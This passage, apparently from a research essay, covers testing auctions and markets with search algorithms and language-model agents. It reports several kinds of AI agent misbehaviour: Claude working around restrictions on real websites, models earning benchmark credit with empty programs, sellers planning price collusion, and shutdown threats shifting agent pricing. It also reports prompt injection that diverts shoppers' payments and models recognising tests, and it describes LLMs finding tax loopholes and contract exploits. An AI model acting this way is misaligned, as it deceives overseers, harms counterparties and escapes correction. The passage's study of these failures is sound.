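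**Reweighting to human data.** A tester can use human data to choose that mix. If version *j* makes bid *b* with probability *Pⱼ*(*b*), she looks for weights *wⱼ* that add up to 1 and bring Σ *wⱼPⱼ*(*b*) as close as possible to the share of human bids at *b*, for every *b*. This fits the whole distribution, whereas the calculation that adds the mean gap between people and the model corrects only the average. The squeezed values have a mean gap of zero, so that calculation would leave five-bidder revenue at 0.583.

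Reweighting simulated participants can't produce behaviour that none of them shows. None of the models in the reserve-price experiment set a price above 80 without special instructions, so no weighting of those answers would reproduce the choices of people who set it at 100. Weights that fit one set of rules may also fail when the rules change, as one of Manning and Horton's mixtures did in variants of the 11–20 game.

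Human data may also miss the rare participants who matter most. If one person in 1,000 were a spoiler, a sample of 500 people would contain none 61 per cent of the time, and reweighting the simulated population to match such a sample would leave spoilers out of the simulation too. A tester who can imagine a spoiler can add one by hand and measure the damage, then vary the number to see how many the mechanism can withstand. She would still need other evidence of how common they are.

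## Automated search for loopholes before deployment

A tester can add a spoiler to a simulation by hand only if she has thought of one. She can also give a program the rules and a goal, such as making as much money as possible, and have it search for strategies nobody has listed. Such a program is a poor model of a typical bidder, but that doesn't matter if the tester is using it to find out what the rules allow.

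### The response-oracle loop

One well-known method is the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2003. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response, the most profitable reply to given strategies. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each participant a short menu of strategies and solve the game restricted to those menus.
2. Fix the other participants' strategies at that solution, and search everything the rules allow for one participant's best response.
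3. Do the same for each of the other participants.
4. Add the new best responses to the menus and solve the larger game.
5. Repeat until no search finds an improvement.

In the earlier auction of two units, bidder A values each unit at 10 and bidder B values one unit at 8. Both menus start with truthful bidding only, so A wins both units and earns 4. If bids are whole numbers from 0 to 10, A has 66 possible pairs of bids. A search of all 66 finds that she would earn 10 by bidding 10 and 0, a strategy called demand reduction that nobody had suggested. B has no profitable change. Once A's menu includes the new strategy, she switches to it and revenue falls from 16 to 0. Neither bidder's search then finds a further improvement.

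If the game has finitely many strategies and every search is exact, the loop ends in an equilibrium of the full game. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that it often ends while the menus are still much smaller than the full strategy sets. In the worst case, though, the loop has to add every strategy.

Large games require a version that takes less computation. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys one, known as PSRO, which estimates payoffs by simulation and usually replaces the exact search with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. PSRO can also train each new strategy against a broader mix of opponents than the current equilibrium, because a reply to one exact equilibrium may be useless against slightly different rivals. Researchers have applied PSRO to sequential auctions, and related algorithms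 have beaten human experts at the video game StarCraft.

The loop can still stop before it finds a loophole. In the second-price auction where A values a painting at 10 and B values it at 8, truthful bidding is an equilibrium, so a loop that starts there stops immediately with revenue of 8. It never reaches the equilibrium in which B bids 0 and A gets the painting for nothing. Starting from several different menus reduces this risk.

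The search also picks up every profitable change in strategy, including the ordinary bid shading that sellers expect in a first-price auction. To separate exploits from normal play, the tester has to record how each new strategy affects the outcomes she cares about, such as revenue or who gets the goods.

### Why a search gives only a lower bound on regret

A search can miss the best strategy, as a short menu can, so the regret it measures is only a lower bound on true regret. Suppose a search of the two-unit auction stops after finding that A can earn 5 by bidding half her value for each unit. Measured regret is then 1, although true regret is 6.

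*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) points out that exact regret can be computed only in small games with discrete choices. In other games, testers have to rely on learned best responses. When the search for these responses fails to improve any player's strategy, some researchers call the result a "resource-bounded" equilibrium. Bighashdel and colleagues explain that this term means only that the equilibrium was not refuted with the resources available.

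Random error can invalidate even the lower bound on regret. Suppose 1,000 alternatives are exactly as good as the current strategy, and the tester estimates each one's payoff with an independent standard error of 1. The best-looking alternative will seem to gain about 3.2, although true regret is zero. The tester can correct this by running the winning strategy again on fresh simulations.

### Proof instead of search

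In formal verification, the tester states a property in precise logical terms, and a program tries to prove that it holds in every case the model allows. *Posting Through the Singularity* (Shapiro, 2026) describes how Microsoft used a verification tool called a model checker to catch bugs in the software that connects Windows to printers and graphics cards. The earlier check of all 1,331 combinations of values and bids in a second-price auction was a very small verification.

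A proof can show that regret is zero for every strategy in the model, including strategies no search would have tried. But it covers only the property the tester wrote down. Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, makes the same point about tax law written as code, which behaves exactly as expected only if the specification is precise enough. When Ann and Ben competed for a pair of licences, no bidder could gain by misreporting a value under a single name, but Ann gained by registering twice.

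Many rules exist only in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into logic before a program can prove anything about them. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), GPT-4o detected an inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three kinds of prompt. A program using logical rules written with a language model's help detected it reliably. If the translation is wrong, however, the program's results will consistently describe the wrong rules.

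### Adversaries in simulated markets

A crude search can disprove a claim about incentives. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a simulated market in which ten shopping agents compete for ten headphone products. Each agent reports how much its user cares about six features, and a matching rule assigns the products. When the agents reported truthfully, the rule achieved 99.1 per cent of the highest possible total value, but one agent did worse than its average under random assignment.

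A blind search over 200,000 alternative reports found one that raised this agent's gain by 33.6, so truthful reporting was not the agent's best response. For comparison, the average agent in 100 other simulated markets gained 19.4 over random assignment.

The search tested each misreport in only one market. A real shopping agent would not know its rivals' reports, and a misreport that helps it against one set of rivals might hurt it against others. To predict that agents will misreport, a tester would have to find a misreport that benefits an agent on average across the markets it might face.

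*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) uses language models as the attackers. In its simulated market, 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 barter three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent produces one good and benefits only from consuming the other two. Either side of a trade can cheat by taking the other's goods without delivering its own.

The researchers first compared eight sets of rules while gradually adding up to 16 scripted defectors that always cheated. Mediation, which lets two traders hand their deal to a neutral program that completes it for both, worked best. The researchers then replaced the scripted defectors with language-model adversaries, whose instructions they refined over six versions.

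| Adversaries | Honest agents' cumulative utility | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted defectors | 1,556 | – |
| Version 1 | 1,773 | +14.0% |
| Version 2 | 1,489 | −4.3% |
| Version 3 | 1,452 | −6.7% |
| Version 4 | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| Version 5 | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| Version 6 | 1,350 | −13.3% |

The sixth version combined a flood of bait offers with claims about traders' intentions that nobody could check. In rounds 51 to 100, it reduced trades between honest agents from 1,912 to 1,367.

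Each row comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the pattern. Ng and Shen suggest that the first version helped honest agents by giving them more trading partners, but that version's effect is larger than the strongest attack's. The six changes have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If chance alone produced that spread, the lowest of six results would typically fall 11 or 12 points below their average, and the sixth version's result is 11 points below it.

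The 13.3 per cent figure also measures only the extra damage compared with scripted defectors, not the total damage from having adversaries in the market. The adversaries aimed to hurt honest traders, and participants seeking profit might behave differently.

Ng and Shen call mediation robust because honest agents kept gaining from trade under every attack. But their search was small, covering six versions of a prompt, and they refined attacks only against mediation. A rule that let agents cut ties with cheats had reached 1,352 with scripted defectors, almost the same as mediation under the strongest attack. Nobody knows which rule would do better if both faced adversaries designed to defeat them.

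### Searching tax rules

Tax law is close to a one-player game for a taxpayer. The rules stay fixed while she looks for the most profitable legal arrangement, so a single best-response search may be enough without the rest of the loop.

In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated a selection of tax and company laws into code. Their simulated multinational could set up subsidiaries, license a patent to them or transfer the patent's ownership. Its revenue was fixed at $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. A program searched for company structures with high profits after tax and set-up costs.

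Structures that sell in all four countries earn the same revenue, so ideally they would pay about the same tax. But when the researchers ranked them by profit, they found sharp steps between groups. The most profitable group used two Dutch tax provisions about 2.9 times per plan, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 times in the other groups. A second program searched for features the profitable structures shared and recovered the outline of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

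This shows that a search can reassemble a known scheme when the relevant laws are already in the model. Finding an unknown scheme is harder, because the tester doesn't know which of thousands of provisions to translate into the model. Fratrič and colleagues also warn that their results come from a finite sample and one interpretation of the law.

Language models can work directly from legal text. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, collected 36 known American tax schemes. They gave two models the facts, the goal and the relevant law behind each scheme, but not the steps. A tax expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 strategies fully worked, as did 7 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. The models had help, because the researchers gave them only the legal passages known to permit a scheme.

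The researchers also changed one step in each known scheme so that it would certainly fail, and asked newer models whether the result was still legally viable. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20 of the 36 broken schemes, Gemini 2.5 Pro 14 and o3 12. A search that relied on such a model to judge the candidate loopholes it generated would produce many false alarms.

Those models are now old, and searches have moved beyond known schemes. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes researchers who used language models to find a substantial number of vulnerabilities in German law that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded before. They add that courts neutralize most such exploits through interpretation. A gap in the text of a law is therefore weaker evidence of a working exploit than a gap in a program that runs exactly as written.

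### Blockchain markets, where the rules are code

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that applies its rules automatically, for example by exchanging one currency for another at a price it calculates. A tester can copy the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment and run the deployed contract on the copy, with its real balances and the other contracts it depends on. This removes the usual difference between the real rules and the simulated ones.

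*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses such copies to build a benchmark from 541 past attacks. It tests ten combinations of language models and software tools on three tasks.

| Task | Cases | What the score measures | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 541 | Share of cases with both the type and the location of the flaw correct | 37.5% |
| Exploitation | 200 | Average share of the original attacker's profit recovered | 43.7% |
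| Patching | 94 | Share of cases where the attack fails and normal transactions still work | 23.4% |

In the exploitation task, the researchers told the models what kind of flaw the contract had and where it was, so the scores do not show that exploiting a flaw is easier than finding one. The 43.7 per cent is also an average share of profit, so it could combine complete successes with partial ones.

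Some of the detection score may come from the model remembering incidents in its training data. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.3 per cent on older incidents and 20.9 per cent on the 86 from 2025 or later, after its training data ended. Its exploitation score fell less, from 44.9 to 38.8 per cent. The benchmark dates from June 2026, and newer models probably do better.

GPT-5.5, the best model at exploitation, recovered $57.4 million on the copied blockchains at a cost of about $2.39 per case, or roughly $480 in total.

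A repair that closes a loophole can easily block normal use as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 98.9 per cent of the original attacks, but only 1.1 per cent of the patches also let normal transactions through. A contract that rejects every transaction is safe from attack, but nobody can use it. Designers should therefore test a repaired rule on honest participants as well as on the exploit.

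Nearly all of the benchmark's attacks finish within one transaction. Nobody else can act between the steps of a transaction, so holding other participants' behaviour fixed is realistic for these attacks. Other participants could respond to an attack that takes several transactions, but a copied blockchain does not simulate their responses.

A designer testing a contract before launch also has less real data to copy. She has the exact code, but she has to guess how much money the contract will hold and which other contracts will depend on it. Waiting for real data is risky, because only 153 of the 541 contracts were designed to allow later changes.

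### Confirming that an exploit is real

An exploit found in a simulation proves a flaw only in the modelled rules, so the tester still has to confirm it against the real ones.

Every contract in the benchmark had a flaw that somebody had already exploited, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would flag a sound contract. Such false alarms seem to be common. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, cite an analysis of 4,364 contracts reported as vulnerable, about 75 per cent of which were considered unexploitable. They propose having a program write and run an attack for each reported flaw. The program succeeded on 98 of 104 contracts from a standard collection and on 9 of 11 real-world cases. These contracts had known flaws, so the results suggest that the program would confirm most real problems, but they don't measure how many false alarms it would remove.

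Even an exploit that works in simulation may depend on an error in the simulator, and a search is good at finding such errors. Suppose a simulator calculates profit correctly for 999 strategies and overstates it by 50 for one other. If bidders choose among the 1,000 strategies at random, their average profit is overstated by only 0.05, which a tester would probably miss. But if the strategies' true profits differ by less than 50, a search for the highest profit will pick the strategy whose profit is overstated.

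A real auction might keep the deposit of a winner who withdraws, while the simulator's code omits the deposit. The search would then produce a strategy of bidding very high and withdrawing whenever the price is bad. A tester can catch this by checking each step of the exploit against the actual rulebook.

A search can also exploit errors in the scoring. An early version of the blockchain benchmark gave partial credit for any attack program that compiled, and the models earned this credit by submitting empty programs. Huang and colleagues then changed the score to reward only profit.

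### The same tools in participants' hands

A program that finds tax loopholes for a government can also find them for a taxpayer. Fratrič and colleagues use the same prototype to investigate whether AI can expose loopholes and whether it can make tax planning available to more people.

Other researchers limit what they publish. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 of their tax schemes with researchers at the US tax authority but published only five, to keep the rest away from people building tools for taxpayers and out of future models' training data. The researchers who searched German law published only vulnerabilities they thought would cause no serious harm if exploited. Huang and colleagues used attacks that were already public, on contracts that their owners had since repaired or abandoned, or that attackers had emptied.

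Withholding examples doesn't stop participants from searching for loopholes themselves, because they need to know the rules to take part. The designer's main advantage is that she can search first, while the rules are still a private draft and easy to change. The German researchers think lawmakers may need to use advanced AI this way when they write legislation.

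## Simulating markets whose participants are AI agents

If the bidders in an auction will be AI agents, meaning language models that use tools to act for an owner, the designer doesn't need to ask whether a language model bids as people do. The designer can run the simulation with the same model, and real bidders may make the same mistakes it makes there. Even the similarity between copies of a model is realistic if most owners will use that model.

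This argument is sound, but it covers only the model. An agent's bids also depend on its owner's goals and instructions, its tools, its memory of earlier auctions and its opponents. Owners choose most of these after the test, and the company that supplies the model may replace it with a new version. The test may also use the wrong type of model. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), which studies simulated markets made up entirely of AI agents, notes that commercial trading systems often use specially trained models instead of a general model with written instructions, and that real markets also include people.

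An agent with tools can do more than bid. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. This kind of behaviour can't appear in a simulated auction that accepts only bids.

### Bids that barely respond to the payment rule

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) reports how GPT-4o bid in auctions where the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. Each auction had three bidders, with private values from 0 to 49. In equilibrium, bidders in a third-price auction bid more than their values, because the winner usually pays far less than she bids.

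| Payment rule | Equilibrium bid, share of value | GPT-4o's bid, share of value | Revenue in equilibrium | Revenue with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Second-price | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Third-price | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The revenue columns show the seller's average revenue as a share of the highest possible value, assuming for simplicity that every bidder bids exactly the stated share of her value. GPT-4o wrote a short plan before each bid, and under every rule 60 to 68 per cent of the plans were to bid below value.

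Going by this table, a seller facing GPT-4o bidders would earn 40 per cent more from a first-price auction than from a second-price one. That may be true of agents with these instructions, but the owners are paying for their agents' mistakes, and changing a few words in the instructions can reduce them. In second-price auctions, four models including GPT-4o missed the truthful bid by $3.20 on average. With the same models and auction, the error fell to $1.29 when the instructions explained what happens after winning and after losing, and rose to $4.71 when the models were instructed to be averse to risk.

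Version drift, a change in behaviour from one model version to the next, can be just as large. Zhu and colleagues also tested four newer models, whose average error in the standard second-price auction was only $0.03. They then described the same payment rule in different words, saying that the winner pays a "price to win" equal to the highest bid by anyone else. Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid its exact value under the original wording, now often bid two-thirds of it, as if the auction were first-price. Its average error rose to $8.70. The new wording did not affect GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini. A designer therefore needs to test the exact text that agents will read, as well as the rule it describes.

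### Shopping agents that take the first offer

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which language models act for both customers and businesses. In a typical purchase:

1. A customer's agent receives a request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with live music, and searches for businesses.
2. It asks some of them about prices and facilities.
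3. The businesses' agents answer and propose orders.
4. The customer's agent pays for one of the proposals.

The customer gains the value of the order minus its price, but an order that lacks anything she asked for is worth nothing to her. The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. But with an ordinary search, longer lists of results led agents to make worse choices. In the restaurant market, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

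Every model also favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. These rates don't measure how much customers lost, which depends on how much better the later proposals were. The simulated businesses didn't learn from experience. Real ones that noticed the pattern might compete to reply first and put less effort into their prices.

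A designer could hold all proposals for a minute and show them together. This looks promising for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which showed almost no preference for any position in a list of search results. The delay could replace one bias with another for the small model Qwen3-4B, which chose the third business on the list 57 to 67 per cent of the time.

The researchers also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, including familiar advertising tricks, such as fake awards and invented reviews, and prompt injection, which is text disguised as instructions to the model that reads it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, prompt injection often diverted every payment to the manipulative business. Whether the same marketplace rules looked safe or disastrous in a test would therefore depend on the model used. A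 designer who will let customers bring any agent has to test the weaker ones too.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Researchers worried about pricing software before language models existed. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported that simple Q-learning programs in a simulated market could keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with each other. Later studies found that the result depended on the programs' settings, the structure of the market and whether the competitors used the same algorithm.

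Language models can also talk to each other. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated a market in which five buyers and five sellers could all name prices in each of 30 rounds. Each seller valued one lot of metal at $80 and each buyer valued it at $100. In half the 20 sessions, sellers could send each other one message per round. Nobody told the sellers to collude, but when they could send messages, their private reasoning contained more plans to coordinate, and their asking prices were higher and grew more alike.

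The experiment is good evidence that these models try to collude when they can talk, but only weak evidence that they succeed. The average sale price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, a difference small enough to be chance. Total profit was lower with messages, at $451 compared with $613, though this could also be chance. Dividing profit by the margin per lot suggests that sellers sold only about half as many lots with messages. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would balance supply and demand.

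The same study shows how an owner's instructions can cancel a rule's effect. In some sessions, a monitoring program read the sellers' messages and punished collusion. In some sessions, the sellers' instructions included a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if profit margins were too low.

| Average sale price | No monitoring | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | $90.52 | $86.24 |
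| Threat from the chief executive | $96.26 | $96.16 |

An exchange that tested monitoring with the standard instructions would find that it lowers prices by about $4. If the sellers' owners then added the threat, monitoring would make almost no difference.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, published in October, show that the way an owner connects a model to the market can matter as much. Their main simulation has sellers of identical goods, with all customers buying from the cheapest. Any seller can win the whole market by slightly undercutting the others, so the equilibrium price in a single round is close to cost. Most of the standard learning algorithms they tested ended up near that price. They then tried language models in two set-ups:

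- Full history: in every period, the model reads the recent prices, including its rival's, and names one price.
- Summary: every 25 or 50 periods, the model reads a summary of its own results and assigns a probability to each price on a list. A program draws prices from that list until the next update.

Consumers kept 15 per cent of the total gains from trade when both sellers used the full-history set-up, and 95 per cent when both used the summary set-up. Most of this difference came from the information each model received. In a second market, where the products differed slightly, the researchers changed one feature of the full-history set-up at a time. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the excess over the equilibrium price, and so did summarising the history.

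A marketplace operator might therefore decide to hide sellers' prices from each other. When a full-history seller faced one that used summaries and updated every period, hiding the full-history seller's prices from its rival lowered the average market price from 0.36 to 0.26. But competitive prices in that market are about 0.13 or less, so hiding prices removed less than half of the excess over the competitive level. Each average comes from a single run of 300 periods and could easily change if the run were repeated.

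Bichler and colleagues conclude that a test has to cover the whole deployed pricing system. They recommend varying whether sellers see rivals' prices, whether they get raw or summarised histories, whether they give one price or several, how often they update and how much they remember. Even with only two settings for each of these five features, there are 32 kinds of seller, which can form 528 different pairs and 5,984 different groups of three, before the tester changes the model or the instructions.

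### Agents that recognise a test

A simulated market may look artificial to the model. The agents in the double auction, for example, traded "unspecified heavy metals", which no real exchange would list. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because someone is watching, or worse because nothing real is at stake, so the tester can't assume the error goes in a particular direction.

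*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models were shown 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. A score of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means that the model rated every test record as more likely to be a test than any real record. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than that company's older ones. The scores measure whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act differently as a result.

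Searching an agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested is a poor substitute. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 made such remarks in about 9 per cent of the records from one safety evaluation, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing such remarks had little or no effect on the answers of several reasoning models.

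*The Evaluation Differential* proposes measuring the behaviour itself, by comparing what a model does on the same task when it recognises a test and when conditions resemble real use. A market tester could run an auction once with a notice that it is a test and once through the interface real customers will use. If sellers ask $90 in the first run and $96 in the second, the declared test understates prices by $6. If the prices match, the model may act the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised both runs as tests.

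The UK AI Security Institute partly defends testing in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). It argues that if a test uses the same tasks as real use, a task that makes the model suspicious will do so in both, so the test is still representative. This argument suits markets fairly well, because a routine purchase looks much the same whether or not anyone delivers the goods. It doesn't cover clues from the surroundings, such as a website with no history or a payment that never arrives.

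### Evidence from real trades

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a rare case in which agents traded real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. It then negotiated on their behalf for a week without further human involvement. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market with the same people and belongings, but only one, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, led to real exchanges. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. This comparison of models depends on deals that nobody carried out, so it is closer to a simulation with real owners and goods than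 to a field result.

In Project Deal, aggressive instructions made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set, but in the double auction, the chief executive's threat raised prices by almost $6. The studies used different models, and telling an agent to bargain hard is milder than threatening to shut it down. With 69 people, Project Deal could also have missed a moderate effect. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that an instruction will have the same effect in different simulated markets.

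One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The agents knew only part of what their owners wanted, because the interviews had lasted less than ten minutes. A simulation that gives each agent its owner's exact values cannot produce this mistake.

Some apparent field evidence is mostly simulated. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports on agents that trade in financial markets, but only 18 per cent of their positions were real orders. The system simulated the rest at live market prices and deducted a fee of 0.09 per cent for buying and selling. The operator acknowledges that real orders can get worse prices than simulated ones. A trade that gains 0.10 per cent before the fee is profitable in the simulation but loses money if the real price is 0.02 per cent worse.

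### Safety factors and retesting

A market designer could multiply a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, much as engineers design a beam to carry several times the load they expect. If agents fall for a fake offer in 2 of 1,000 simulated purchases, a designer using a factor of ten would plan for this to happen in 2 per cent of real purchases.

If the simulation shows no failures, multiplying by ten still gives zero. The designer can avoid this by starting from the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible, about 0.3 per cent after 1,000 runs without a failure, and planning for 3 per cent. The factor of ten is harder to justify. Engineers can load beams until they break, but very few markets have both a simulated and a real failure rate to compare. No multiplier could have predicted the effect of rewording one rule, which raised Claude Sonnet 5's average error from zero to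 $8.70.

A safety factor also can't correct a ranking, because multiplying two failure rates by the same number leaves them in the same order. The factor is most useful when the designer has some real data. If a failure occurs in 2 per cent of simulated purchases and 6 per cent of purchases in a small live trial, a factor of three is a reasonable starting point for that failure in that market.

Retesting at every model release deals with version drift more directly, and it is cheap compared with recruiting people. But a new release can also affect agents that haven't changed. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, had ten simulated users choose among six language models to answer factual questions, then added a seventh, Qwen3. DeepSeek V3.2's share of the questions fell from 21 to 12 per cent, while Kimi K2.5's stayed at 29 per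 cent. With so few users, the exact figures mean little, but a designer has to retest the other models as well as the one that changed.

Owners can also change an agent's instructions, memory or access to prices without a new release. Bichler and colleagues suggest keeping records of each pricing agent's model version, instructions, memory and the information it received. A marketplace that required such records could retest the set-ups its sellers use, instead of guessing which of the 528 pairs matter. It should keep older versions in the test while some owners still use them.

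In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) recommend combining simulations with other kinds of evidence and exposing a system to real consequences in stages. They warn that individually safe agents may not be safe together. Their advice is for an organisation that controls all its agents. The operator of a public marketplace does not control all the agents in it, but can still limit how much an agent with a new model may spend until its real trades resemble its simulated ones.

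## Participants that search better than the simulator

A tester stops looking for exploits when the launch date arrives or the money runs out, but participants can go on looking for as long as the mechanism runs. The search budget is the computation, time and number of attempts that someone spends looking for profitable strategies. The gap between the two budgets gives rise to a general argument against relying on clean tests:

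1. A test finds only the exploits that its search reaches.
2. After launch, participants will together search for longer than the tester did, with more money at stake and with later models.
3. If the test missed any exploits, participants will therefore probably find them.
4. A clean test therefore says little about how the mechanism will perform against them.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

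Suppose a tester makes 300 independent runs and none finds an exploit. If each run had a chance *p* of finding one, the probability of 300 clean runs would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent, so the tester can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is no higher than that. *Missing data as data* credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the general shortcut that the upper limit after *n* clean trials is 3/*n*.

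A limit of 1 per cent does not rule out much rarer exploits. The table shows how likely someone is to find an exploit at least once.

| Chance per attempt | 300 test runs | 100,000 attempts by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 63% |

A thousand participants who make 100 attempts each are enough to reach 100,000.

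If 300 simulated runs turn up no exploit, that is good evidence against exploits that are easy to find but almost no evidence against rare ones. Suppose the designer thought before the test that there was a 50 per cent chance of an exploit that would turn up in one run in 100. After 300 clean runs, she should lower that to about 5 per cent. For an exploit that would turn up in one run in 10,000, she should lower it only to 49 per cent.

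Even the 1 per cent limit can be too low. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a trial reports none. If a tester's checks detect only half of the exploits in her runs, the limit doubles to 2 per cent. If her 300 runs are 30 different runs, each repeated ten times with little change, it rises to about 10 per cent.

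### Attempts that build on each other

The table assumes that participants search as the tester did, only more often, but a participant can learn from each attempt. Suppose an exploit has three steps, with 20 possible actions at each. A program that picks all three actions at random succeeds about once in 8,000 attempts, so it has about a 4 per cent chance of finding the exploit in 300 runs. A participant who can tell when a step has worked needs about 20 attempts per step, or 60 in all.

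In attacks on copied blockchains, Huang and colleagues found that the models typically made many calls that earned nothing. Once they had identified how the flaw worked, often after testing it with a small transaction, they took the maximum profit within a few more calls.

A tester can learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each attempt was to succeed, even if it failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to know whether any of tens of thousands of requests would get dangerous instructions from a language model. For each request in a small test, they measured the probability *p* that it would do so, even when *p* was tiny. Among the most dangerous requests, −log(−log *p*) lies close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare such requests are. They extended that line to predict the worst request in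 a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

Someone testing a market could try the same thing by recording how close each simulated strategy came to making a profit. The method can correct for a larger search but not for a different kind of search, because it relies on requests after launch resembling those in the test. The attackers in this experiment also did not adapt to earlier failures.

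### How much a larger search budget buys

Evidence from software testing suggests that participants may not find much more just by searching longer. Fuzzing finds bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied almost 300 programs and found that each additional flaw required an exponential increase in computing power. In their illustration, a company finds nothing new with 25,000 machines, then finds and fixes five critical bugs with 2.5 million. By their estimate, an attacker who runs the same software on 5 million machines has at most about a 15 per cent chance of finding another.

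Suppose a mechanism has a series of exploits, and each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of finding the first, 1 in 100 of finding the second, 1 in 1,000 of finding the third and so on. A tester with 1,000 attempts will find 2.7 of them on average, and participants with 100,000 attempts will find 4.7. Making 100 times as many attempts turns up only two more exploits, but one may be enough to ruin the market.

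The result also depends on both sides using the same method. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) compares four ways of finding flaws. In its projections, programs that alter inputs at random without seeing the code find nothing new after a few months, while the other three still find flaws ten years later. A later model that searches in a new way is therefore a greater threat to a tested mechanism than more copies of the tester's model.

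Higher stakes make it worthwhile to search for longer. If an attempt costs $2 and one in 10,000 succeeds, finding the exploit costs $20,000 on average. A tester with $5,000 will probably miss it. A participant who could earn $1 million from it has a reason to keep going, even if she thinks there is only a one in ten chance that it exists. She can make 30,000 attempts for at most $60,000, and if the exploit exists, they would find it 95 per cent of the time. Her expected revenue is therefore $95,000, which is more than the search would cost.

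That calculation leaves out the work of turning a flaw into a profit. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns that making flaws cheaper to find doesn't reduce the price of a working attack to the cost of running a model. The extra work slows participants more than it slows the tester, who needs only enough evidence to justify changing the rule.

### Superhuman Go programs with simple weaknesses

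Experiments with the board game Go suggest that simulated participants can miss strategies even when they play extremely well. KataGo, a Go program trained by playing against itself, is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called adversaries, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

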